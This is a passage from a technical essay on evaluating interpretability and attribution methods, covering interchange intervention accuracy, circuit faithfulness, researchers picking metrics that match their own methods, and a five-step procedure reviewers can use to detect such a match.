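Here $H$ is the algorithm, $N$ the network, $X$ the variable, and $\Pi$ the features aligned with $X$. The arrow means that the variable or the features take their values from the second input, $c$, while the rest of the computation runs on the first input, $b$.

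*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns directions in a hidden vector that maximise this accuracy on training pairs. Mueller and colleagues then compare methods by IIA on test pairs, and DAS consistently does best. They find this unsurprising because DAS is the only method that learns its features with supervision from the algorithm, and they treat it as an upper reference point for the others. Most of the other methods also use IIA in training, to fit the mask that selects their features.

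A high IIA does not always mean that a method has isolated a specific feature. For the answer to multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2, DAS averaged 95 per cent over all layers, while swapping the entire hidden vector averaged 61 per cent. In the best layer, however, DAS reached 97 per cent and swapping the entire vector reached 100, probably because a late hidden vector already contains the answer. DAS did better than the full swap on the position of the answer, where a method has to separate the position from the answer itself.

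DAS can also fail even though it is trained on the metric. It averaged 31 per cent for the carry variable in Gemma-2, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance. The model may have no carry variable, or it may store one in a form that DAS misses because it only looks for linear directions.

That restriction makes the result meaningful. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted map can align any neural network with any algorithm. For example, suppose a hidden vector preserves both numbers in the sum. A sufficiently complex map can compute the carry from them, represent it as a separate feature, and convert any change to that feature into the hidden vector of a sum with the desired answer. The alignment then looks perfect even if the network itself never computes a carry.

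Requiring a linear map rules this out, but only by assuming that networks store information linearly. Without that assumption, Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to choose between a simpler map and a more accurate one. This matters in practice because *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from non-linear methods on this part of the benchmark. Such a method still has to generalise to new pairs, which the proof does not guarantee. Even so, its higher IIA could come from either a better description of the network or a map that does more of the computation itself.

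### Reproducing behaviour as the goal

Developers of these methods can reply that reproducing the behaviour under ablation is their actual goal. If the claim is that certain edges are enough to reproduce the output on a type of prompt while the other edges carry values from altered prompts, then $D(C)$ measures this directly. Searching for the lowest value is the right procedure, and a low value on new prompts is good evidence for the claim. As with Zhou and Shah's search over words, Goodhart's law becomes a problem only when the score is used as a proxy for something else.

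Claims about mechanism usually go beyond what low divergence alone can support. Bhaskar and colleagues found one circuit in CodeLlama-13B for answering from instructions and another for answering from examples, and they infer that the model relies on shared mechanisms in the two settings. They also found that each circuit performed well on the other's prompts and that the circuits had many edges in common, which supports this inference.

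Sufficiency also doesn't show that a circuit is complete. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output. ACDC removes the first head it tries, because the other still produces the output, and then has to keep the second. The resulting circuit reproduces the output but omits half of the mechanism. In GPT-2 Small, their searches also tended to miss heads that make the correct name less likely, although these heads are part of how the model computes its answer.

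A circuit's good score may come partly from the search method. Conmy and colleagues scrambled a trained network's weights so that it could no longer continue repeated sequences, then searched it for circuits that imitated the original network. All the methods matched the original much more closely when they searched the trained network, but two pruning-based methods also made progress on the scrambled one. A circuit found in the scrambled network cannot explain how that network continues repeated sequences, because the network cannot continue them.

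Finally, measuring faithfulness does not show what the parts of a circuit do. Two researchers could agree on every edge in the IOI circuit but disagree about which head detects the repeated name. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks test whether methods can locate a circuit but largely leave out explanations of its components.

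## How authors choose metrics for their own methods

The MIB benchmark fixes the prompts, the ablation and the score before anyone submits a method. But in most papers that propose an attribution method, the people who invented the method also decide how to test it.

Authors can choose a metric that matches their own method, and so favours it, without acting in bad faith, because both follow from a sincere view of what importance is. Someone who thinks a word matters if the output changes without it will invent a method like occlusion and test it by deleting words. If they think of importance as sensitivity instead, they will compute gradients and test them by adding a little noise.

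Authors also choose the replacement value, the cut-off above which a feature counts as important, the datasets and the settings of every method. Suppose a new method is no better than an old one, so that each has an even chance of winning any test. If the authors try five independent tests, the new method has a 97 per cent chance of winning at least one. Real tests overlap, which lowers that figure, but these choices also allow many more than five tests.

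*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) points out that researchers tend to accept a poor result from a competing method but look hard for a programming error when their own method does badly.

### Making each of three methods win

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed how much one of these choices can change a result. They trained a BERT model on SST-2, the two-class version of the film-review sentences that Zhou and Shah used, and compared three attribution methods on it. The first, leave-one-out, is here another name for occlusion. The second, Marg, replaces a word instead of deleting it, and averages over the replacements to which BERT assigns a high probability. The third, HEDGE, scores a word or phrase by replacing everything else with padding tokens, which are filler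 symbols, and measuring how far the prediction then is from the boundary between the classes.

The first two tests in the table change the words that an attribution ranks highest and measure the drop in the model's confidence. The last pads the words ranked lowest and measures the area under the confidence curve. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Method | Delete top words | Replace top words with likely ones | Pad bottom words |
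|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.896 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.874 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.984 |

Each method scores best on the test that alters the text the same way the method does. Marg leads by only 0.013 in the middle column, but it also scored best when Ju and colleagues measured the area under the curve for the same replacements, with 0.617 against 0.666 for leave-one-out (lower is better).

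HEDGE came last in all four tests that changed the top words, so Ju and colleagues designed the padding test to suit it. The padding test changes both which words are removed and what replaces them, and either change could explain the reversal. A reader who saw only the last column would probably not find the test odd, because it works much like sufficiency.

Authors don't always choose the metric that most favors their own method. In the experiment, HEDGE did worst on the deletion test, which comes from the paper that introduced HEDGE.

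Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using such tests to compare attribution methods quantitatively, which goes further than the results require. The deletion column is good evidence that leave-one-out best identifies the words whose deletion will change this model's output, and someone may want to know that. But two equally ordinary tests rank two other methods first, so the column is weak evidence that leave-one-out is the most faithful method in general.

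Authors who avoid perturbation tests can use other metrics, such as agreement with human judgement, but Ju and colleagues find problems with those too. They trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a document, then replaced the questions with empty text, and the model kept its original answer 64.0 per cent of the time. People could hardly answer without the question, so an attribution that faithfully gave the question little weight would agree poorly with human annotations.

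Another criterion is stability, which requires that similar inputs get similar attributions. Ju and colleagues built a classifier that first selects a fifth of the words in a sentence and then bases its prediction on those alone. They searched for rewordings that changed about a tenth of the words and left the prediction unchanged. For 31.8 per cent of the sentences, they found one that made the classifier select entirely different words. Because they searched for extreme cases, the figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary rewording has this effect. An attribution that correctly reported this change would score badly on a stability metric. Someone whose method produces smooth, steady scores might choose stability as the test in good faith.

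### Cut-offs, images and pipelines

Smaller choices can also decide a ranking. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared seven methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions by how well the highlighted pixels overlapped with the outline of the lesion. An attribution gives every pixel a score, so the evaluator needs a cut-off above which a pixel counts as highlighted. The table gives the overlap for five of the methods at three cut-offs, with each map's scores scaled to run from 0 to 1. XRAI is a version of integrated gradients that scores regions instead of pixels.

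| Method | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| SmoothGrad with integrated gradients | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

LIME rises from fourth place to first even though its own score doesn't change. Aksoy claims that the cut-off can alter rankings "by over 200 percentage points", but that number is the change in the gap between integrated gradients' score at one cut-off and its score over all cut-offs. Integrated gradients ranks last at all three cut-offs.

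Aksoy adds up the overlap across 19 cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95, which prevents authors who adopt this measure from picking a convenient cut-off. By this measure, XRAI ranks first and LIME second. Weighting every cut-off equally is still a choice, and it helps methods like LIME, whose maps barely depend on the cut-off.

The ranking also depended on the choice of images. Blur IG, a version of integrated gradients that uses blurring, came second of the seven methods on small lesions and sixth on large ones. All these results come from one network and one dataset, and they measure agreement with a doctor's outline rather than faithfulness. Still, they show that two research teams could report their results honestly and recommend different methods.

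In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (July 2026) measured how large such effects are relative to the differences that researchers want to detect. They worked in a neighbouring field, on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. To judge whether the features are interpretable, researchers have one language model describe each feature in words and another score the description. The study varied four parts of this pipeline: the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of those descriptions. It also varied the autoencoder's architecture, which the scores are supposed to compare.

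On all four scores tested, and for both language models, the pipeline accounted for more of the variation than the architecture did. For one score on the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variation and the architecture for less than 7. The ranking of two architectures also changed with the metric, so a developer could pick the metric that favoured a new design.

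Those shares describe the scores of individual features, while papers usually compare averages over many features, where random differences partly cancel. Even so, the average of that same score on the smaller model ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the texts. Van der Ben and colleagues add that some of this variation may be real, since a feature can respond to one kind of text and not another. Running every architecture through the same pipeline removes much of the problem for comparisons within a paper, but not between papers.

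### A new method with a new measure

Cui and Fan (2026) replace the usual tests altogether in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*. Their method applies integrated gradients to the features in any chosen layer of an image network, using the features that a black image produces in that layer as the reference. They concede that, by traditional standards, its results for the early layers of VGG, an image classifier, appear very poor. They judged this by looking at heatmaps, as they report no deletion or overlap scores.

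Cui and Fan have real arguments against judging heatmaps by human opinion or by removing features. Comparing heatmaps with the regions people consider important assumes that the model is good and reasons as people do, an assumption that Ju and colleagues also reject. Removing features breaks up the relationships between them. Cui and Fan compare this with a couple who have a child. Without the man there would be no child, so a removal test gives him all the credit, but it also gives the woman all the credit for the same reason. They also argue that early layers hold only partly processed features, so a heatmap that correctly assigns the output to those features may not look like the object in the picture.

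They propose replacing these tests with the completeness metric, which they call the *attribution error*. It is the gap between the sum of the scores and the difference between the model's outputs for the image and for a black image.

On 5,000 photographs, their method had an error of 0.18 in the first of VGG's five stages. LayerCAM, an older method that weights a layer's features by their gradients, had an error of 287.7. LayerCAM discards negative gradients, and a version that keeps them had an error of 9.3.

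Integrated gradients satisfies completeness by definition. With perfect integration, the error would be zero for any network and any image, so the 0.18 measures how finely the integral was approximated. Cui and Fan acknowledge this when they argue that integrated gradients is bound to be more precise than a single gradient and that experiments are hardly necessary. In another experiment, on an object detector, they reran the images with the largest relative errors using 2,000 integration steps instead of 256. They also concede that comparing their method with the older one in that experiment is, strictly speaking, inappropriate because the two use different references.

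Dividing the difference in output equally among all the features gives zero error on every image. This attribution beats Cui and Fan's method on this measure, yet it reveals nothing about the model. Scores meant to divide the output should add up correctly, but adding up correctly doesn't show that each feature has received the right share.

The arguments against the old tests could all be correct without supporting this particular replacement. A better metric should at least give low scores to attributions that everyone agrees are bad, and the attribution error doesn't. A better metric should also rank other people's methods more accurately than the old one does on models whose important features the experimenters know. To test their early-layer heatmaps, Cui and Fan could train a network on pictures in which a small patch determines the label. If the heatmaps highlighted the patch while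 the conventional scores stayed low, that would be evidence for their view.

The reason for rejecting the old metric should also apply no matter which method the metric favours. Zhou and Shah met this condition when they dropped a metric on which random attributions did best. Cui and Fan apply their objections to traditional standards less evenly. They still use those standards on the object detector, where they judge that their heatmaps match the correct regions more closely than the older method's.

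### When a matched metric is fair

Authors need not limit their tests to metrics unrelated to their methods' objectives. Wang and Wang, who require the goals of a method and a metric to be compatible, show how badly a good explanation can fare on an unrelated metric. The *pointing game* checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box drawn around the object. Wang and Wang applied it to a linear model that classifies handwritten digits, where weight times value gives each pixel's exact contribution. The explanations scored 100 per cent.

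Then they changed the weight of the top-left pixel for every class so that this pixel contributed more than any other. All the class scores rose by the same amount, so the model's predictions and its accuracy of 79.5 per cent stayed the same. The explanations were still exact, but their pointing score fell to zero.

In this example, the corner pixel contributes most to the score of each class, so an explanation that points to it is right about the scores. But the pixel doesn't affect which class wins, so a user who wants to know why the model chose 7 over 1 could reasonably object to that explanation. Whether the metric is unfair depends on which question the explanation was meant to answer.

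A metric can also be mismatched to the shape of a method's attributions. Wang and Wang tested six methods by removing single pixels from photographs, and three always did better than the others. The top pixels of those three are scattered across the image, while the other three highlight connected areas. Greying out isolated pixels disturbs a classifier more than greying out a solid patch, and early in the removal even random pixels lowered the model's score faster than those chosen by Grad-CAM. The test therefore puts methods that highlight whole regions at a disadvantage that has little to do with which regions they highlight.

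A metric that matches a method's own objective is fair when all the methods being compared are designed to compute the same thing. If two programs both estimate Shapley values, the right test is how far their estimates are from the exact values. A matched metric is also fair when the claim is no broader than the metric. For example, a deletion test can settle the claim that a ranking finds the words whose deletion changes the output most. Zhou and Shah's defence of optimising the metric holds for claims this narrow.

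Authors who see a bad result on a test can always dismiss the test as incompatible with their method's goal. This objection is more convincing if they state what their scores mean before they present results, and if they also leave methods with other goals out of their ranking.

### New methods in their own papers and in later ones

Researchers in other fields have measured how often new methods perform best in their inventors' own tests. *The self-assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) describes how journals and referees in computational biology require authors to compare their method with others, which makes the authors "judge, jury and executioner". It reports that the authors' own method comes out best in an unreasonable majority of cases.

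*The self-assessment trap*, a 2011 Simply Statistics blog post, describes a series of talks on programs that align short stretches of DNA. Every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own program first and an existing program, Bowtie, second. The only safe conclusion was that Bowtie was best, since none of the speakers had a reason to favour it.

Boulesteix and colleagues reviewed 55 articles on classification methods, published between 2010 and 2012, that compared at least two methods on real data. In 43 of them, the authors introduced a new method, and none found it worse than the existing ones. The other 12 articles only compared existing methods, and five of those named no clear winner. Only somewhat more than a third of the 43 articles reported that the new method was generally superior. The rest reported that it performed about as well as others, often with some other advantage such as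 speed.

These counts can't show how much of the pattern comes from the choice of tests. Researchers rarely publish ideas that fail, so we would expect a literature without failures even if every published test were fair. A better design is to compare the same pair of methods across papers. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) did this in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, using methods for cleaning up data from a chip that measures DNA methylation, a chemical modification of DNA. For each pair, they recorded how often the newer method beat the older one, counting ties as half, first in the paper that introduced the newer method and then in papers by people who had invented neither.

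| What they counted | Newer method wins in its own paper | Newer method wins in later neutral comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Separate tests within papers | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

The newer methods were better on average, since they won more than half of the neutral comparisons, but the papers introducing them made them look much better than they were. The gap between those papers and the neutral comparisons is smaller when Buchka and colleagues count each test separately, because even a method's inventors often report some test that it loses. *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* recommends using several criteria because usually no method is best on all of them. Using several criteria helps less with attribution methods if all the criteria remove features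 in the same way.

Buchka and colleagues caution that they did not search the literature systematically and that the person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral. They could not calculate confidence intervals because the comparisons depend on one another. Their counts also cannot separate the effect of a favourable metric from the effects of favourable data, better tuning or luck.

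It isn't clear whether anyone has made such a count for attribution papers. Wang and Wang complain about by-product metrics but don't count wins. As in bioinformatics, attribution researchers often lack a correct answer to test against and can choose among many measures, so a similar bias is likely. But the 30-point gap comes from one family of methods and can't be used to estimate the size of the bias elsewhere.

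Such a count would also miss part of the problem. Boulesteix and colleagues call a comparison neutral if its main purpose is to compare, its authors are reasonably impartial, and they choose the criteria, methods and data rationally. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* adds that the authors should know all the methods about equally well. These conditions guard against careless tuning and convenient datasets, but much less against a matched metric that has become standard. If impartial researchers test occlusion by deleting single words, as the field has long done, occlusion will win again, and the later papers will appear to confirm the first one. To detect this, a survey would have to record how closely each metric matched each method, as well as who ran the test.

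## How to detect an advantage from a matching metric

A reviewer can check a single paper for a matched metric in five steps. The first is to compare the metric's formula with the method's objective, because this needs no data and shows which scores deserve suspicion.

### Step one: write the method and the metric in one notation

Let $f(S)$ be the model's output when it sees only the words in the set $S$, and let $N$ be the whole text. Occlusion and deletion rank correlation then become

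$$\phi_i = f(N) - f(N\setminus\{i\}) \qquad \text{(occlusion)}$$

$$m(e) = \rho(e, \delta), \quad \delta_i = f(N) - f(N\setminus\{i\}) \qquad \text{(deletion rank correlation)}$$

The match is easy to see here because the right-hand sides for $\phi_i$ and $\delta_i$ are identical. When a metric resembles the method less closely, the reviewer can check the four ingredients that a method and a metric can share. The table does this for occlusion and the metrics that Zhou and Shah used. It has no column for a trained evaluator because none of them involves one.

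| Metric | Quantity | Removal | Words removed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion rank correlation | Same | Same | Same (one at a time) |
| Decision flip after removing the top word | Similar | Same | Same (one at a time) |
| Share of words removed before a flip | Similar | Same | Different (growing sets) |
| Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency | Same | Same | Different (growing sets) |

The last two metrics match occlusion less closely, but are not independent of it, because they also delete words. The removal column is the hardest to fill in because papers often give the replacement value only in an appendix or the code, and a reviewer may have to ask for it.

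### Step two: look for a change of order

The next step is to score every method on the matched metric and on others that have less in common with it. On Zhou and Shah's film-review sentences, occlusion ranks first of six explainers on deletion rank correlation, but fifth on both the share of words removed before the prediction flips and comprehensiveness minus sufficiency.

Ranks don't show how large the change is, and the raw scores are in different units. The table rescales the scores so that, for each metric, 0 is the score of a random explanation and 100 is the best known score.

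| Method | Deletion rank correlation | Flip after top word | Share removed before flip | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 100 | 100 | 67 | 65 |
| LIME | 53 | 96 | 94 | 90 |
| SHAP | 37 | 85 | 77 | 80 |
| Integrated gradients | 37 | 59 | 69 | 67 |
| Gradient | 16 | 31 | 38 | 30 |
| E\* (search) | 44 | 94 | 100 | 100 |

The *interaction contrast* is the method's lead on the matched metric minus its lead on another metric:

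$$C = \left[s_m(A) - s_m(B)\right] - \left[s_u(A) - s_u(B)\right]$$

Here $A$ is the method under review, $B$ is a comparison method, $s_m$ is the scaled score on the matched metric and $s_u$ is the scaled score on the other metric. Occlusion leads LIME by 47.5 points on deletion rank correlation and trails it by 25.2 on comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, so the contrast is 72.7 points. The contrast is 79 points against SHAP, 65 against integrated gradients and 49 against the gradient. Relative to each of the four methods, then, occlusion does much better on its matched metric than on the other metric.

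However, the contrast measures more than matching. Occlusion also gets the best possible score on flips after removing the top word, but it leads LIME by only 4 points on that metric. The contrast between deletion rank correlation and the flip metric is still about 44 points, even though occlusion gets the best possible score on both. Deletion rank correlation depends on the order of every word, while the flip metric depends only on the top word, and LIME usually finds one that works about as well as occlusion's.

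The contrast is also symmetric, because subtracting LIME's lead on deletion rank correlation from its lead on comprehensiveness minus sufficiency gives the same 72.7 points. Someone who trusted deletion rank correlation could present that number as evidence that the other metric favours LIME. The formulas in step one show that occlusion's first place was automatic, but they don't show that the ranking under the other metric is correct.

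The ranking of methods can also change from one metric to another for reasons unrelated to a match. Gevaert and colleagues tested 14 attribution methods on eight image datasets. On photographs, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did well on some metrics, and three methods based on modified gradients did well on others. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that this is because Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP produce coarse maps, while the other three produce fine-grained ones.

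Two of those three are DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image, and DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several references. DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60 to 80 per cent of ImageNet images by most metrics, but DeepLIFT won on most MNIST images by almost every metric. The results reversed even though the definitions were the same on both datasets, so a reviewer should compare matched and unmatched metrics on the same model and inputs.

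It helps if the second metric differs from the first in only one component, as when Blücher and colleagues kept their score and changed the replacement value. The contrast also needs a measure of uncertainty. Gevaert and colleagues found that most metrics rank methods inconsistently from one image to the next, and they recommend a paired statistical test across images. Authors can calculate the contrast for each input and report the average with a confidence interval.

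### Step three: find the floor and the ceiling

The common scale in step two comes from this formula:

$$s(e) = \frac{m(e) - m(\text{random})}{m(\text{search}) - m(\text{random})}$$

On comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, LIME covers (0.649 − 0.006) / (0.720 − 0.006), or about 90 per cent, of the range between a random explanation and Zhou and Shah's beam search. SHAP covers about 80 per cent. If a new method that optimises this metric reached 95 per cent, its lead over LIME would be half that of the beam search, so the lead alone would be no reason to think the method uses a better notion of importance.

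Removing $l$ random words leaves $L-l$ random words, so averaged over all values of $l$, random deletion and random insertion give the model the same texts. This metric's floor is therefore exactly zero in expectation, and the 0.006 is sampling noise.

The ceiling is less certain because a beam search can miss the best ranking. Its score is a lower bound on the maximum, so LIME's true share of the range is at most 90 per cent. LIME's share appears to be 93 per cent when measured against the search with a beam of one. Zhou and Shah found little improvement beyond ten beams, but that doesn't prove the search is close to the optimum.

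For short texts, an evaluator can calculate the ceiling exactly without trying all the orders. Each term of the metric depends on which words are in the top $l$, not on their order within it. Let $V(S)$ be the best total that any ranking can have accumulated once the words in $S$ fill the top places. Then

$$V(S) = f(S) - f(N\setminus S) + \max_{i \in S} V(S\setminus\{i\})$$

starting from $V(\varnothing) = f(\varnothing) - f(N)$, and the highest possible score is $V(N)/(L+1)$. A sentence of 19 words has 524,288 subsets, so the calculation needs that many model outputs. That is too slow for a whole test set but practical for a sample of sentences, which would show how far the beam search falls short.

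Gevaert and colleagues also measure methods against a random explanation, but they set the top of the scale at the best method they tested. That method scores 1 even if a search could do far better. Setting the top by search avoids this problem, but the search then scores 100 per cent by definition. The scale can show how much higher than LIME an explanation could score on a metric, but it can't show whether E\* is a good explanation.

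### Step four: try explanations that carry no information

If a metric gives a high score to an explanation that reveals nothing about the model, then a high score for a new method is weak evidence too. The best-known example concerns *class activation maps* (CAMs), which explain an image classifier by adding up the feature maps of one of its layers with different weights. Grad-CAM is one of them. Many papers evaluate such maps by multiplying the image by the map, so that unimportant pixels turn dark, and comparing the model's confidence before ($y$) and after ($o$):

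$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\max(0,\, y_j - o_j)}{y_j} \qquad \text{average increase} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[o_j > y_j]$$

*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) presents a map called Fake-CAM, which is one everywhere except the top-left pixel, where it is zero. Multiplying an image by this map leaves it almost unchanged. A lower average drop and a higher average increase are better. On a ResNet-50 and the whole ImageNet validation set, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.38 per cent, against 8.61 for the best real method, Score-CAM. Its average increase was 47.5 per cent, against 46.0 for Score-CAM.

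Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM beats the real methods on both average drop and average increase for all six networks they tested. Their results support this for average drop, but Score-CAM had the higher average increase on the two largest networks (47.9 against 44.0 per cent on ResNet-101). Fake-CAM had the worst deletion score on every network. Insertion was less reliable at exposing it, since Fake-CAM beat three of the five real methods on VGG-16. Nearly all pixels in a Fake-CAM map have the same value, so its insertion score depends on how the program breaks ties.

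Poppi and colleagues responded with a metric called ADCC, the harmonic mean of three quantities: one minus the average drop, one minus the *complexity* (the map's average brightness), and *coherency*, which measures whether the method returns the same map when it explains the masked image. Fake-CAM has the maximum complexity, so its ADCC is close to zero.

But a slightly different empty map does well. Take a map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at zero and one at one. It never changes, so its coherency is perfect, and its complexity is about 0.5. If halving the brightness of a photograph costs the model 10 per cent of its confidence, then

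$$\text{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{0.5} + \frac{1}{0.9}} \approx 0.73$$

which is level with Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, on one of Poppi and colleagues' networks. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) also finds that a trivial explanation can get a misleadingly high ADCC, and proposes a replacement. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) repeats the warning about Fake-CAM and calls for better evaluation, but average increase is still one of its three main metrics.

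### Opti-CAM and the metrics close to its objective

Fake-CAM shows that average drop is a poor metric. It doesn't show which real methods the metric favours, and for that the reviewer has to go back to the definitions. Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, choose the weights of the feature maps separately for each image, so as to maximise the class score on the masked image:

$$u^* = \underset{u}{\arg\max}\; f_c\big(x \odot S(x;u)\big)$$

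where $S(x;u)$ is the map with weights determined by $u$, scaled to the size of the image, and $\odot$ multiplies it with the image pixel by pixel. Average drop and average increase evaluate the same class on the same masked image. The objective uses the raw class score and the metrics use the probability, but the masking is identical.

The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50. They added the *average gain* metric. *Learning Discriminative Representations to Interpret Image Recognition Models* (Torres Figueroa, 2024) gives it as the average of $\max(0, o - y)/(1 - y)$, the share of the remaining confidence that the masked image gains.

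| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) | Average gain (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.8 | 46.0 | 1.6 | 50.7 | 28.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.2 | 44.4 | 17.6 | 66.3 | 14.7 |
| Score-CAM | 8.6 | 56.7 | 26.6 | 65.7 | 16.3 |
| Extremal perturbation | 38.1 | 22.5 | 9.5 | 70.7 | 15.0 |
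| Opti-CAM | 1.5 | 92.8 | 68.8 | 62.0 | 19.7 |

Opti-CAM is far ahead of the other real methods on the three metrics that match its objective, but it ranks last of the seven real methods in the full comparison on the other two, insertion and deletion. The reversal is weaker on VGG-16, where Opti-CAM ranks sixth on insertion but second on deletion.

Score-CAM weights each feature map by the model's confidence when that map alone masks the image. It therefore partly matches the first three metrics too, and it comes second on all of them. Extremal perturbation searches for a mask that maximises the class score, but it also restricts which masks it can use and adds a regularisation term to the objective. It has the worst average drop of the seven methods, although a reviewer who looked only at the main term of its objective would have predicted a good score.

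In *Visual interpretability*, a set of slides, Sicre (2023), one of Opti-CAM's developers, says that the three metrics "are aligned with our optimization objective". This disclosure lets readers discount a lead on those metrics. The abstract of the Opti-CAM paper says that the method largely outperforms other CAM methods on "the most relevant classification metrics" but does not mention the match.

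Zhang and colleagues introduced average gain because Fake-CAM scores well on average drop and average increase. Average gain solves that problem because Fake-CAM leaves the image nearly unchanged, so the model's confidence barely rises. But average gain matches Opti-CAM's objective even more closely than average drop does. Average drop stops improving once the masked image reaches the original confidence, while average gain and the objective keep improving as confidence rises further.

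The Opti-CAM paper discounts insertion and deletion because these metrics favour small, compact maps, and Sicre adds that the metrics run the model on unnatural images. The second objection applies to average drop too, since a photograph darkened by a soft mask is unlike the training data. The first objection could be right, and other researchers could test it by giving several methods maps of equal area and checking whether Opti-CAM still comes last.

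Zhang and colleagues also question whether an attribution should point to the object. VGG-16's confidence fell by 67.2 per cent on average when they showed it only the contents of the box around the object, but by 44.0 per cent when they showed it only the background. Another reason for caution is that Fake-CAM beat all the real methods on five of the seven localisation metrics in the same paper.

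An attribution method can also achieve a low average drop while making a definite error. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024), researchers used a VGG network that receives no information from the bottom of the image. They tuned Opti-CAM to reach a low average drop, as its developers recommend. Opti-CAM still gave some credit to the unseen region, as did every other CAM method they tested except HiResCAM. Average drop cannot penalise this error because darkening or keeping pixels that the model ignores doesn't change its output.

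### Step five: test the metric itself

Several researchers have proposed general tests of whether a metric is reliable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) measured how well metrics agree with one another. According to Gevaert and colleagues, the study found that scores depend heavily on details such as whether the evaluator replaces pixels with zeros or random noise, and that metrics all meant to measure accuracy seem to measure different things.

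Gevaert and colleagues extended the analysis to more metrics and methods, and again found low correlations between most metrics. Different versions of the same metric mostly agreed well. On ImageNet, for example, deletion with a constant colour and deletion with blurring had a correlation of 0.87. Other studies found that the ranking of methods was unstable when they changed the replacement value. Both results can hold because Gevaert and colleagues calculated each correlation across images for one method at a time, then averaged over the methods. If a metric added 0.2 to one method's score on every image, these correlations would stay the same, but the ranking of methods could change. These correlations therefore cannot detect an advantage that a method gets equally on every image from matching the metric.

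Their measure of consistency can even reward one. *Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 when a metric ranks the methods identically on every image, and about 0 when the rankings are random. Consider a metric that always puts one of six methods first, because it matches that method's objective, and ranks the other five at random. Over many images, its alpha is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement by chance}} = 1 - \frac{10/3}{35/6} \approx 0.43$$

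In their worked example, Gevaert and colleagues discard metrics with an alpha below 0.3 and then prefer those that correlate weakly with the others. The useless metric would pass the first test and could well pass the second. Recalculating alpha without the method under review would expose the problem, because alpha would fall from 0.43 to 0.

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, propose *diagnosticity*, which measures how often a metric scores a relatively faithful explanation above a random one. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best. A metric like insertion rank correlation would fail this test, since Zhou and Shah found that random explanations scored higher on it than real ones. Deletion rank correlation would probably pass, because all six explainers average well above a random explanation on it, but a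 metric that passes can still be biased among real explanations.

MetaQuantus, a framework from *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023), tests whether a metric is reliable by checking its scores under two conditions: they should hardly change under minor noise, but should change clearly under disruptive changes. Zhou and Shah's artificial metric, the negative distance from one chosen method's output, would generally do well on both tests, because a little noise barely changes the distance and a random explanation is far from the chosen output.

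These tests help identify metrics that are noisy or barely respond to the explanation. But a test that examines only the metric cannot detect whether the metric matches a particular method's objective.

### Metric interference in machine translation

Machine translation has a similar problem. Its automatic metrics are often models trained to predict how people would rate a translation, and developers use the same metrics to improve their systems. They may filter the training data by metric score, or generate several translations of a sentence and keep the one that scores highest. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term *metric interference* for tuning and evaluating a system with the same or related metrics. The tuned systems' scores then agree less well with human judgement.

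Their most relevant finding for step two is that interference also distorts metrics related to the one the developers optimised. Switching to a second metric is therefore not enough when both metrics learned from similar data. The equivalent in attribution is a second metric that removes features in the same way as the first.

When two translation metrics conflict, researchers can ask bilingual readers which translation is better. People can't settle a conflict between attribution metrics this way, because they can see whether a heatmap highlights the dog but don't know whether the network used the dog.

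## Independent tests, comparison methods and disclosure

When attribution metrics disagree, experimenters can build a dataset in which a network has to use a feature they chose. An attribution that misses this feature is wrong, even if it scores well on deletion or insertion.

### Planting features that a network has to use

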